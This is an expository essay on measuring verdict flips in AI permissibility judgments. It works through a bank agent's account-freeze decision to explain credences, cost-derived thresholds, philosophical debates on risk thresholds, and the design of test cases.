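# Measuring how often small changes in evidence flip an AI system's permissibility verdicts

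## What a verdict flip is and what a flip rate counts

A permissibility verdict is an answer to the question of whether someone may do a certain act in a certain situation. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give such verdicts in words, as when a user asks whether it would be wrong to skip a sister's wedding. They can also give them through actions. For example, a model working as an agent, which operates software on someone's behalf, gives a verdict on a payment by sending it or holding it back.

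Either way, the verdict depends on the system's evidence state, meaning everything it has learned about the situation by then, and a slightly different set of facts can change "permissible" to "impermissible". To measure how often this happens, researchers give a system pairs of cases, each with an original and an edited version, and compare the verdicts. A flip occurs when the two verdicts differ, and the flip rate is the share of pairs in which this happens. The rate is hard to interpret because a changed verdict may be a sign of good or bad judgment, and both count equally.

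### Permissible on the evidence

A verdict on an act may depend on all the facts or on the agent's evidence. *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent* (Kiesewetter, 2011) adapts an example from Frank Jackson in which a patient will die without treatment. After studying the evidence carefully, his doctor concludes that treatment A will cure him and treatment B will kill him, but the reverse is true. She gives him A, and he dies. She did the wrong thing given all the facts, but the only thing a decent doctor could have done given her evidence. Nobody would want a doctor who gave B against that evidence, even though it would have saved him.

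Derek Parfit kept both judgments and gave them separate names, as The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* explains. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, supposing we knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing we believed what the available evidence gives us decisive reason to believe, and those beliefs were true. Parfit also had a belief-relative sense, which depends on what the agent actually believes.

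Some philosophers deny that evidence settles what a person ought to do. Objectivists such as G. E. Moore and Judith Jarvis Thomson would hold that the doctor ought to give B, since B is the cure. Jackson's original case challenges this view. Jill, a physician, has a patient with a minor skin complaint and a choice of three drugs. Drug A will very likely relieve the complaint without quite curing it. Of drugs B and C, one is a complete cure and the other is fatal, and Jill cannot tell which is which. She should obviously give A. Yet objectivists have to hold that she ought to give whichever drug is the cure, so Jill knows for certain that A is *not* what she objectively ought to give. Objectivists reply that she would deserve blame for giving anything else, but that blame is separate from what she ought to do. Kiesewetter objects that this does not explain how Jill could reason her way to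 giving A, which everyone agrees is the reasonable choice.

This dispute matters less for testing an AI system than one might expect. Both camps agree about what a sensible physician does in Jill's position, and a test of judgment can only require what the system could have worked out from the information it had. Kiesewetter (2012), in *A Dilemma for Parfit's Conception of Normativity*, quotes a passage in which Parfit himself says that a person deciding what to do can ignore the fact-relative sense.

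The choice between an evidence-relative and a belief-relative standard matters more. A belief-relative standard would let an agent escape an obligation by failing to believe an inconvenient truth despite overwhelming evidence. It would excuse a system that skipped half the file. It would also be very awkward to apply, because a model's beliefs are harder for a tester to determine than the contents of the file.

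Practical rules are evidence-relative too. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees American brokerage firms. Its *Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults* (2022) lets a firm place a temporary hold on a vulnerable customer's transaction if, among other conditions, the firm "reasonably believes" that financial exploitation has happened, is happening or will happen. A hold can meet that condition even if there turns out to be no exploitation. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, has a similar standard, under which Claude acts reasonably if it does its best on a sensible reading of the information available, even if that information later proves false.

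### The frozen account

Suppose a bank's AI agent is allowed to freeze an account if it suspects that somebody is stealing from an elderly customer. Banks already use AI to detect fraud, and the lawyers Gilfix and Gicqueau warn in *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk* that its alerts may shape legal claims about what a bank knew before it released a suspect payment. If the agent fails to act on a real theft, the customer may lose her savings, but if it freezes her account when nobody is stealing from her, she cannot pay for her medicine.

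A credence is the probability that a reasoner gives to a claim. Here the reasoner is the agent, and the claim is that somebody is stealing from this customer. The easiest way to calculate a credence is from odds. If, before anyone looks at the details, accounts like hers include one case of theft for every four innocent ones, the odds of theft are 1 to 4. The credence is the first number divided by the sum of the two, which is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%.

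Now the agent notices some odd transfers. What they are worth depends on how much more often such transfers turn up when there is a thief than when there is none. If they appear in 40% of thefts and in 10% of innocent cases, they are four times as probable given theft, and that 4 is their likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 would mean that the transfers were no evidence at all, and a ratio below 1 would count against theft. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, has a simple form here:

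$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Multiplying odds of 1 to 4 by 4 gives even odds. Then a neighbour reports that a new acquaintance has been pressing the customer for money. If the neighbour would make such a report in 60% of thefts and 15% of innocent cases, the report's likelihood ratio is also 4, and the odds rise to 4 to 1.

Suppose the file also says that the neighbour and the acquaintance have quarrelled. The neighbour might now make the same accusation in 24% of innocent cases. Sixty divided by 24 is 2.5, so the report still points towards theft, but less strongly.

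| What the agent knows | Likelihood ratio of the latest item | Odds of theft | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kind of account | none | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| The odd transfers as well | 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The transfers and the neighbour's report | 4 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| The transfers and a less reliable report | 2.5 | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |

The multiplication holds only if the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether there is a thief, meaning that the transfers then make the neighbour's report neither more nor less likely. If the neighbour spoke up only because the customer had mentioned the transfers, the report mostly repeats what the agent already knew, and its ratio should drop towards 1.

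The figures are only illustrative, since a real neighbour's statement has no exact likelihood ratio. The edit changes one detail about one witness, and this lowers the credence from 80% to 71%. The transfers are the same, and the theft is still neither proved nor disproved. Whether the verdict should change depends on the decision threshold, the credence at which the right verdict changes. If a freeze requires 75%, the agent may freeze the account on the original file but not on the edited one. If 60% is enough, it may freeze the account on both.

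### Evidence, presentation and chance

The quarrel is an evidential edit because it changes what the agent knows, or how reliable that knowledge is. Anthropic makes the related point that unverified reasons can still raise or lower the likelihood that a request is malicious. An unverified claim usually has a likelihood ratio closer to 1 than a verified one, but the ratio need not be exactly 1, so an agent that threw out every unverified report would misjudge its evidence.

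A verdict can also change when the evidence stays the same. Suppose someone puts the file's transfers in a table instead of a paragraph, or moves the neighbour's report to the top. The odds are still 4 to 1, so this is a neutral edit, and if it changes the verdict, the cause is presentation. Presentation includes how a tester asks the question. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) vary how everyday quarrels are told. They separately vary the protocol, for instance by having the model explain itself before it gives a verdict instead of after, which adds no fact about the quarrel.

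A verdict can change even when the case file stays the same, because a language model usually draws each next word at random from a set of weighted options. An agent might freeze the account in 70 runs out of 100 and leave it alone in the other 30. Its verdict rate for freezing is then 70%, which a single run can't show. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore run the unedited case three times, take the most common verdict as the reference, and measure how much the model varies by itself before they attribute a changed verdict to an edit.

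In principle, a tester can distinguish chance from the other two by running the same input again. Evidence and presentation are harder to tell apart. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva use disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong. One of their edits adds a remark about the other party, such as "They've done this kind of thing before". They class it as a persuasion cue that leaves the core conflict unchanged. That may be right for a family argument, but in the bank's file, the same remark about the customer's new acquaintance would be evidence of theft, quite possibly better evidence than the transfers, and an agent that ignored it would be making a mistake. The tester therefore has to classify an edit by how it changes the odds, because its size is a poor guide.

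### What one number hides

In a hypothetical test on 100 such files, the tester makes each neighbour a little less reliable, also tidies up the wording, and runs the agent once on the original and once on the edited version. The threshold is 75%. The evidence supports a freeze in every original file, and the edit takes the credence below the threshold in 30 of them. The verdict flips in 30 pairs.

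An agent that did the arithmetic correctly would flip in exactly those 30 cases and make no mistakes. An agent that reacted to the new wording, such as "alleges" where the original had "reports", could flip in 30 other cases and in none of the right ones, which makes 60 mistakes. An agent that ignored the files and froze accounts at random 18% of the time would also flip in about 30 pairs, since the chance that two such runs disagree is 2 × 0.18 × 0.82, or just under 30%. All three agents have a flip rate of about 30%, so nobody could tell from that figure which of them to trust with someone's savings.

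The three influences can also offset one another. A weaker witness makes the agent less likely to freeze, but more alarming wording may cancel that effect, in which case the tester records no flip and never learns that anything went wrong. The tester can avoid this by changing one thing at a time and keeping separate counts for repeated runs on the identical file, neutral edits, and evidential edits.

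The count also depends on how many verdicts there are to choose from. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva allow five, including that the other party is at fault and that no one is. A move between those two counts as a flip even though the person who asked is not at fault in either, so the researchers also sort flips by whether that person's blame is reversed. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, test agents instead of advisers and record only whether the agent takes one particular action, so waiting for a human counts as not taking it. A bank agent that went from "leave the account alone" to "ask a supervisor" would not have flipped on that scheme, but it would have if asking were a third category.

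Even when flips are counted accurately, a lower flip rate is not always better. Libert and colleagues ask whether a system's behaviour expresses a coherent policy, meaning a mapping from situations to verdicts that responds when the morally relevant features change and otherwise stays fixed. A flip is unwarranted if the edit does not justify it, as when the agent lets a thief carry on because someone typed "alleges". The agent misses a flip if it keeps its verdict when the edited evidence called for a change, as when it withholds a customer's money on the word of a neighbour with a grudge. An agent that froze every account would have a flip rate of zero but would miss every warranted flip. FINRA also treats needless blocking as an error, since its rule on holds does not protect a firm that blocks transactions without a reasonable belief that there is exploitation.

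### Advisers and agents with incomplete files

Models already advise people on moral questions and act in their place, two roles that *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) distinguishes. Verdict flips matter in both. An adviser usually gets only one side of a story and cannot interview the other people involved. If its verdict depends on how the story is told, users who write well get better verdicts than users who don't, for the same conduct.

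Agents have a similar problem with higher stakes. Anthropic considers a case in which Claude, during a task, finds evidence that the company it is working for is running a massive fraud. Claude may not know of an innocent explanation or an investigation already under way. It cannot always check a claim or discuss it with a colleague, and someone may have planted the evidence to provoke it. Scale makes the problem worse because a model can repeat an error, such as misjudging the word "alleges", on every file that contains the word, while a bank clerk would repeat it only on the files he or she handles.

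When a file contains little evidence, the best response is often to ask for more. In the example, calling the customer might help more than any calculation. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) argue that both advisers and agents need to recognise when they should gather information before giving a verdict. Of the 69 papers on the moral competence of language models that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, only 3 tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information, while 28 tested whether verdicts were consistent across similar cases or repeated questions.

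## Why some flips cannot be avoided

A reasoner that weighs every fact correctly will still change its verdict after some small edits. If the evidence in a file weakens in small steps, from plainly justifying a freeze to plainly not justifying one, a yes-or-no verdict has to switch at some step.

Suppose a series of files on the elderly customer's account runs from 5% credence in theft (odds of 1 to 19) to 95% (19 to 1). If each file raises the odds by a tenth, the series takes 62 steps. An agent that leaves the account alone given the first file and freezes it given the last must change its verdict somewhere in between, so two nearly identical files will get opposite verdicts. Smaller steps add more pairs with matching verdicts but cannot remove the flip.

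A careful agent changes its verdict once, so its flip rate is 1 in 62. An agent with a flip rate of zero gives the same verdict on the 5% file and the 95% file, so it ignores the evidence. A flip rate of zero proves much less on a narrower test, such as one where every file lies between 5% and 30%, because a careful agent wouldn't flip there either.

These flips are compatible with a standard assumption about rational choice, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls Continuity. It says that an impermissible choice would still be impermissible if the probabilities were very slightly different, but how slight the difference must be depends on the case. If a freeze requires a probability of 75%, a file at 74% can rise by half a point without changing the verdict, while a file at 74.9% cannot. No size of edit is therefore safe for every file.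 Continuity does settle the verdict at exactly 75%, where both freezing the account and leaving it alone are permissible. If freezing were impermissible there, it would also have to be impermissible just above 75%, where it is permissible. The same reasoning applies to leaving the account alone, which is permissible just below 75%.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

The right place for the jump depends on how bad each mistake would be. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, gives each possible outcome a number for how much reason there is to bring it about. For each act, it multiplies each outcome's number by that outcome's probability and adds the results. It permits only the acts with the highest total. In the case of Jill and the three drugs, the Stanford Encyclopedia assigns +100 to a complete cure, +90 to a partial cure and −100 to death. Drugs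 B and C each total 0, and the safe drug A totals 90.

For the bank, suppose that a wrongful freeze costs 3, a missed theft costs 1, and a correct verdict costs nothing. If *c* is the credence in theft, a freeze is wrongful with probability 1 − *c*, and leaving the account alone misses a theft with probability *c*:

$$\text{expected loss if frozen} = 3(1-c) \qquad \text{expected loss if left alone} = c$$

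Freezing is permissible when its expected cost is no greater than that of not freezing, which is true when *c* is at least 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. In general, the threshold is the cost of a wrongful freeze divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of a missed theft, so it depends only on the ratio between them. The threshold is 50% when the costs are equal and 90% when a wrongful freeze is nine times as bad as a missed theft.

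With a threshold of 75%, the neighbour's quarrel should flip the verdict on the original file, because it lowers the probability from 80% to 71%. Suppose a second file also contains a cashier's note that the acquaintance stood at the counter and answered every question for the customer. If the note is independent of the other evidence and has a likelihood ratio of 4, the odds before the quarrel are 16 to 1, or 94%. The quarrel still divides the odds by 1.6, because it reduces the neighbour's likelihood ratio from 4 to 2.5. That leaves 10 to 1, or 91%, so the account should stay frozen even though the same quarrel justified a flip in the original file.

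### The flip rate of a faultless reasoner

Even a reasoner that makes no mistakes should flip some verdicts after such an edit. Suppose a large set of files has credences spread evenly from 0 to 1, and we weaken the evidence in each so that the odds fall by a factor of 1.6. The reasoner flips only where the credence starts at 75% or more and ends below it. Those files start with odds between 3 to 1 (a credence of 75%) and 4.8 to 1 (82.8%). The reasoner therefore flips in 7.8% of the files, and all of those flips are warranted.

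An edit that strengthens the evidence by the same factor flips files that start between 65.2% and 75%, which is 9.8% of them. The rate also varies with the strength of the edit and with the threshold:

| Odds divided by | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.4% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 1.6 | 11.5% | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 30.0% | 17.3% | 7.3% |

All nine figures describe perfect judgment on the same files.

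The choice of files matters even more. If the tester keeps the threshold at 75% and the factor at 1.6 but uses only files between 70% and 90%, the files that should flip cover 7.8 points of that 20-point range, and the faultless rate rises to 39%. If half the files lie below 10% and the rest above 90%, the rate falls to zero. Two teams could therefore report 39% and 0% for the same faultless system, and a reader might conclude that one team had tested a much worse product. Flip rates from different sets of files are comparable only if the sets have a similar share of files near the threshold and the edits are of similar strength.

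### What a wrong verdict costs near the threshold

Mistakes close to the threshold are cheap on average. The extra expected loss from giving the wrong verdict is the difference between the two losses above:

$$|\,3(1-c) - c\,| = |4c - 3|$$

If a missed theft counts as a loss of 1, then at a 75% probability of theft both acts have an expected loss of 0.75, so choosing either one adds nothing. Wrongly leaving the account alone adds 0.2 at 80% and about 0.76 at 94%. Wrongly freezing it adds 0.14 at 71% and 2.2 at 20%.

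The expected loss doesn't jump at the threshold, even though the verdict does. If an agent overlooks the neighbour's quarrel when it should have flipped its verdict, the credence is between 65.2% and 75%, so the oversight adds at most 0.39 to the expected loss. Freezing an account at a credence of 20% because the file has an alarming title adds more than five times as much, yet a tally of wrong verdicts counts each mistake as one error.

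A threshold gives the lowest total loss, but that loss falls unevenly on individual customers. An innocent customer whose account the agent froze at 76% bears the full loss of 3, while another innocent customer at 74% bears none. Whether this is fair to the people just on the wrong side of the threshold is a moral question on which philosophers and lawyers disagree.

### Absolute prohibitions and the two skiers

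Deriving a threshold by weighing harms assumes that preventing enough theft can make up for a wrongful freeze. Some moral theories reject such trades for certain acts. Elizabeth Anscombe, for example, held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime he did not commit, however much good it would do. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) asks what a theory with an absolute prohibition should require when an act only might be of the forbidden kind, and finds three possible answers.

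A theory that absolutely forbids a kind of act could forbid any act that might be of that kind. Then no court could convict anyone, since any defendant might be innocent, and an absolute duty to keep promises would forbid almost everything, since almost any act might break some forgotten promise. If the theory instead forbade only acts that were certain to be of that kind, the prohibition would hardly ever apply, because almost nothing is that certain. That leaves a risk threshold somewhere in between. In machine ethics, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, also reject zero tolerance as too restrictive and describe probability thresholds as the usual suggestion, with the exact limit open to debate.

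The best-known attack on thresholds is in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006). Two skiers are heading down a mountain on separate paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people unless the skier is shot. An absolutist theory permits killing a skier who endangers others deliberately but forbids killing one who does so by accident, and nobody can tell which kind these skiers are. Suppose the theory allows up to a 10% risk of killing an innocent person, and each skier independently has an 8% chance of being innocent. Each shooting is permissible on its own, but the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%, so shooting both is forbidden.

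A defender of thresholds can insist on judging each shot by itself. Smith and Jackson reply by supposing that the marksman could kill both skiers with one bullet. That single act would carry a 15% risk, and it is hard to believe that the number of bullets determines whether shooting is right or wrong.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply that the limit applies to each potential victim separately. Neither skier faces more than an 8% risk of being wrongly killed, so neither has a complaint, and the marksman may shoot both. But the problem returns when several risky acts threaten the same person. Huemer also points out that, under this rule, it is better to expose a great many people to a risk just under the limit than one person to a risk just over it, even if someone in the crowd is practically certain to suffer.

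Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, argues instead that the marksman faces two choices even with one bullet. Similarly, somebody who presses one button that both tells a white lie and steals money for charity has made two decisions. This argument works when the marksman can also shoot the skiers one at a time. If the only options are to shoot both or neither, there is one choice, and its risk is too high. The permissibility of the double shot therefore depends on whether the marksman could have shot the skiers separately, which Tarsney concedes is extremely counterintuitive.

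A threshold derived from expected losses avoids the puzzle, provided that the losses from separate mistakes add up. Take two unrelated accounts, each with an 80% credence in theft. The chance of freezing at least one innocent customer is 36%, above the 25% that the threshold allows for one account. But freezing both has an expected loss of 1.2, while leaving both alone has an expected loss of 1.6, so freezing is the better choice for the pair, as it is for each account.

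Even absolutists can use this method to some extent. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a version in which the value of saving lives approaches a ceiling of 100 as more people are saved, while killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. No number of lives then justifies killing someone known to be innocent, but a large enough number justifies a risk of up to 10% that the person killed is innocent. Lazar's *In dubious battle* considers both approaches to killing under uncertainty and rejects a fixed standard like the criminal courts' "beyond a reasonable doubt".

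None of this eliminates wrongful freezes. If credences are accurate and spread evenly above 75%, one in eight customers whose accounts are frozen is innocent. Huemer likewise points out that any standard of proof short of certainty will in practice lead criminal courts to convict some innocent people. One possible justification is Sven Ove Hansson's principle that a person may be exposed to a risk if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. The customers at risk of a wrongful freeze are also the ones freezes protect from thieves. This justification fails if the innocent customers who lose access to their money are mostly people whom thieves rarely target.

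### The charge of arbitrariness

Critics often complain that deontological theories, whose prohibitions do not simply give way to better consequences, set arbitrary risk thresholds. Tarsney illustrates the complaint with a half-remembered promise. The critic asks how there could be nothing wrong with going to a ball game if the credence that this would break a promise is 0.27, but a strict prohibition if it is 0.28, and why the line should fall there even if there has to be one.

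Tarsney's own answer doesn't require an exact value for a broken promise. Suppose you must choose between a game and helping a friend paint her house, which you may have promised to do. If you did promise, keeping your word is better than any mere pleasure and breaking it is worse than any mere inconvenience. If you didn't, the game is worth 20 to you and painting is worth 5. When the probability of a promise is 50%, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some of them. Both have a 50% chance of an outcome worth at least 20, but painting is certain to be worth at least 5, while the game has only a 50% chance of that. Painting then *stochastically dominates* the game, and it is hard to see what could justify choosing the game. At 49%, painting no longer dominates, because the game has a 51% chance of an outcome worth at least 20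 and painting has only a 49% chance. This gives a definite threshold of 50%, which drops to 40% if there is also a one-in-three chance that your team will lose and spoil the afternoon.

This argument's weakness is that it sets the same threshold for white lies and for killing. Under it, a judge could punish a defendant who has a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney treats 50% as a minimum standard and allows stricter ones, but admits that once the threshold varies with the seriousness of the wrong, the theory starts to resemble the weighing of harms that deontologists wanted to avoid. Kolker and colleagues similarly warn that a limit tied to an act's benefits could turn into an elaborate form of utilitarianism.

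Comparing expected losses removes most of the threshold's apparent arbitrariness. Freezing the account and leaving it alone have equal expected losses at 75%, and the switch is mild because freezing at 74% is only 0.04 worse than leaving the account alone. The remaining arbitrariness is in the judgment that a wrongful freeze is three times as bad as a missed theft. If it is only twice as bad, the threshold is 67%, and the flip from 80% to 71% that looked warranted becomes a mistake. A tester who counts that flip as correct is therefore making a judgment about how much a customer's access to her money is worth.

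### Smooth and bumpy laws

*Line Drawing in the Dark* (Kolber, 2021) builds on the distinction between smooth and bumpy laws from Kolber's earlier article, *Smooth and Bumpy Laws*. A law is smooth if a gradual change in the input leads to a gradual change in the output. It is bumpy if a gradual change in the input sometimes makes a dramatic difference and sometimes none. The freeze is bumpy because going from 20% to 70% doesn't change the outcome, but going from 74% to 76% does.

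The main example in Kolber's *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (2016) is reckless killing, which American juries may have to classify as manslaughter or murder according to how reckless the defendant was. Recklessness increases by degrees, and it seems punishment should too, but a small difference of opinion about where murder begins can mean decades in prison. Kolber traces this problem to a mismatch between the leading theories of punishment, which are smooth, and the law in practice. If a smooth law draws a line slightly in the wrong place, the sentence is only slightly wrong.

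Jurors usually have to draw the line without knowing the punishment that depends on it. Kolber compares this to being shown a hundred women in order of height and asked where "tall" begins, without being told whether the purpose is to reach a shelf or to play professional basketball. An agent told to freeze an account "if theft seems likely" similarly has to guess a threshold, and two versions of the agent may guess differently. Knowing how much harm it would do by freezing an account wrongly or by missing a theft would at least give the agent a reason to choose one threshold over another.

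The law already does without the line in some medical cases. Suppose a patient is more likely than not to die anyway, a doctor's negligence makes death more likely still, and the patient dies. Under the traditional rule, the family gets nothing because it cannot show that the patient would probably have survived with proper care. Many courts now award partial damages for the lost chance, and Pressman's *Probabilistic Tort Law* (2026) proposes extending this approach to all torts (civil claims for wrongful harm). Pelled's *All-or-Nothing, or Something* offers a general theory of such proportional liability.

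A smooth rule can make the average error larger, though. According to *Proof Discontinuities and Civil Settlements* (2021), the all-or-nothing rule minimises the expected size of errors at trial under certain assumptions. For example, if a claim for $100,000 has a 70% chance of being valid, a court that awards $70,000 is off by $30,000 if the claim is valid and by $70,000 if it isn't, for an average error of $42,000. A court that awards the full amount is off by $100,000 in 30% of such cases and by nothing in the rest, for an average of $30,000. The proportional award is always off by some amount but never by the full $100,000, so someone who thinks that one error of $100,000 is much worse than two of $50,000 may reasonably prefer it.

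### Treating similar cases similarly

Computer scientists have turned the demand for smoothness into a formal condition. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, were concerned with systems that sort people, such as those that decide which credit card a website visitor sees. They require such a system to treat similar people similarly. To make this exact, they let the system answer at random, so that each person *x* receives a set of probabilities *M*(*x*) over the possible outcomes, and they assume a measure *d*(*x*, *y*) of how different two people are for the task at hand. The condition is

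$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y)$$

where *D* is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. For a yes-or-no outcome, one natural choice of *D* is just the difference between the two probabilities of "yes".

Suppose a regulator decides that two bank files differ by ten times the gap between their credences, up to a maximum of 1. Files at 74% and 75% then differ by 0.1. A fixed rule that freezes the second but not the first treats them with a difference in probability of 1, which is more than 0.1 and so violates the condition. The same thing happens wherever the threshold is. If there are files all along the range, the only fixed rules that pass are to freeze every account or none. Dwork and colleagues note that a system which gives everybody the same probabilities always satisfies their condition, so they look for the system with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy it. A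 flip rate of zero is just as easy to achieve, by giving every case the same verdict.

A randomised rule can satisfy the condition and still use the evidence. Suppose the agent never freezes at a credence of 70% or below, always freezes at 80% or above, and in between raises the probability of a freeze by ten percentage points for each point of credence. With credences spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average loss is 0.377 per file, against 0.375 for the fixed threshold. Randomising adds so little loss because it happens only where the two verdicts are almost equally good. It may also discourage thieves from staying just under a known limit. *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* argues that a known legal standard can make people's behaviour bunch inefficiently, and that uncertainty about the standard breaks up the bunching.

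But the lottery moves the unfairness elsewhere. At 75% the agent in effect tosses a coin, so two customers with identical files can get opposite treatment. If a tester runs every unedited file twice, the verdicts differ in 3.3% of files, whereas the fixed rule would always give the same verdict both times. The lottery also does little for the customer in the original example, whose chance of a freeze falls from 100% to 14% once the neighbour's quarrel is known. Dwork and colleagues' condition makes people's chances similar but not their outcomes, which may be little comfort to a customer who can't pay for her medicine.

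A graded answer avoids both sudden changes of verdict and random verdicts. An AI adviser can report that theft is about 71% likely and that the case is close, then report a slightly different figure after a small edit to the evidence. An agent can sometimes grade its actions too, for instance by lowering the daily withdrawal limit as suspicion grows, so that an innocent customer can still buy her medicine. Referring doubtful files to a person does not eliminate flips, because a third verdict adds a second threshold. When an agent must either send a payment or hold it back, it needs a threshold, and some small edits will cross it.

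## Choosing cases and editing the evidence

A reasoner that makes no mistakes can change its verdict in 39% of one set of bank files and in none of another. A flip rate therefore means little until the tester explains where the cases came from and how the edits changed them. It is best to settle the choice of cases and edits before anyone has seen a verdict.

### Finding cases

Everyday cases are easy to write, and people have firm intuitions about them. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) wrote 25 vignettes about jumping the queue at a deli, an airport or a bathroom. In one, a customer has dropped his soup spoon and wants a new one. In another, a diabetic urgently needs sugar. The researchers asked 407 people whether jumping the queue was acceptable, yes or no, and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check.

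The share of people who answered yes varied by degrees from one vignette to the next, so permissibility was graded across the group even though each person could only answer yes or no. If people had simply applied the rule against queue-jumping, nearly everyone would have said no to every vignette. If they had made an exception for anyone who wanted something other than the main service (a spoon rather than a sandwich, for example), each vignette would have drawn almost all yeses or almost all noes.

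A tester can use that share to estimate how far a case lies from people's threshold. If 95% say yes, the case is probably far from it, and if half do, it is probably close. But an even split may mean either that everybody finds the case hard or that two groups find it easy but disagree, so the tester should also ask people how sure they are. Two of the airport vignettes already come close to being an evidential edit of each other. The passenger's flight leaves in 20 minutes in one and in three hours in the other.

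*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) draws on three larger collections: MoralChoice, which has short scenarios with two possible actions; Norm Bank, which has commonsense judgments about everyday situations; and posts from the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva also use. Real posts show how people describe their quarrels, but nobody knows the right verdict on them or how much each detail should count. In constructed cases such as the bank files, the tester sets the credence and so knows the right verdict, but the cases are less realistic. Agentic cases spread the facts over documents and messages that the system has to find for itself. A good test set includes real, constructed and agentic cases, with separate results for each.

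### Near and far from the threshold

A tester who constructs the files can choose how many lie near the threshold. Suppose 40 of 100 bank files have credences spread evenly between 65% and 85%, and the other 60 lie well outside that range. The threshold is 75%, and the edit divides the odds of theft by 1.6. A faultless agent then flips in about 16 of the 40 near files (39%) and in none of the far ones. An agent that flips only in 16 far files has the same total but is much worse.

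The test includes near files because they are informative, even though they may be rare in practice. If only 5% of a bank's real files fall in that range, the same faultless agent would flip its verdict on about 2% of real files after such an edit. If a tester reports the near and far rates separately, each bank can weight them by its own mix of files.

Testers should identify near cases by their evidence or by people's answers, and record the model's own verdict rate separately. If they instead keep the cases on which a model wavers, the test set depends on that model, and a second model would face cases that are close for the first. The verdict rate needs its own record because cases that are ambiguous to people may not be ambiguous to a model. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) started from 680 MoralChoice dilemmas that the dataset's creators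 had classed as highly ambiguous. They selected 302 and gave the original versions to 22 models. For 19 of the models, the median probability of choosing to break the moral rule was below 50%. Newer models from most developers were more decided than older ones.

### Dilemmas the model already knows

Famous dilemmas make poor test cases. The trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one, appears so often in training data that a model may repeat a stock answer without weighing the facts in the prompt. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) re-runs an experiment whose prompt opened with "You know the Trolley Problem". Because those words might trigger the stock answer, the author added a version that describes the scene in full without naming the problem.

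Retelling the story in a new setting is another check. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) replaces the trolley with an aircraft about to crash, and most of the models tested gave answers inconsistent with their answers to the classic wording. One explanation is that the models had memorized the classic version, but the two cases may also differ in some way that matters.

Published psychology items carry the same risk. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 moral scenarios from earlier studies and changed a few words in each, sometimes only a single letter. People rated cutting off a local elder's beard "to shame him" at −2.94 on average, on the immoral side of the scale. When "shame" was changed to "shave", the average rose to 0.48. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, rated the two versions −3.90 and −3.82. It may have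 answered from the familiar wording, or it may have read "shave" as a misprint for "shame". Either way, the tester would record a failure to flip that might not occur on a new case, so it is safer to use new cases and edits that nobody could mistake for typing errors.

### Contrast sets and CheckList

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) worked out the basic method in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, for language systems much weaker than today's. They were worried that models scored well on standard tests by exploiting accidental patterns in them, so they asked experts to edit existing test items slightly, usually in ways that reversed the right answer. One item pairs two photographs with a true sentence saying that two chow dogs, alike in colour and pose, face each other in one of them. Changing "chow dogs" to "cats" makes the sentence false.

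An original item's edited neighbours form its contrast set. A model's *contrast consistency* is the share of sets in which it gets every item right, including the original. On the test with the photographs, the model the researchers tried got 76.4% of the original items and 61.1% of the edited ones right, but only 30.1% of the sets entirely right. The edited items were not simply harder, since the researchers' own scores fell by between 0.4 and 6.8 points on the four tests where they checked themselves.

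The bank files show why consistency is worth reporting beside the flip rate. Suppose every edit takes a file from just above the threshold to just below it. An agent that freezes every account is right about all the originals and wrong about all the edited files, so its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is zero. But consistency also depends on the size of the sets. An agent that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, has a consistency of 64% on pairs and 33% on sets of five, so testers should compare consistency only between sets of equal size.

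Contrast sets mostly contain edits that should change the answer. A test of permissibility also needs edits that shouldn't. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a testing method adapted from software engineering that covers both. In an *invariance test*, the tester changes something irrelevant, and the output should stay the same. For example, changing the city mentioned in a tweet should not affect whether a program judges the tweet positive or negative. In a *directional expectation test*, the tester changes something relevant, and the output should move a certain way, or at least not the opposite way. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline should not make the tweet's score more positive. In 34.6% of such tests, the score from Google's commercial system rose by more than the tolerance of 0.1.

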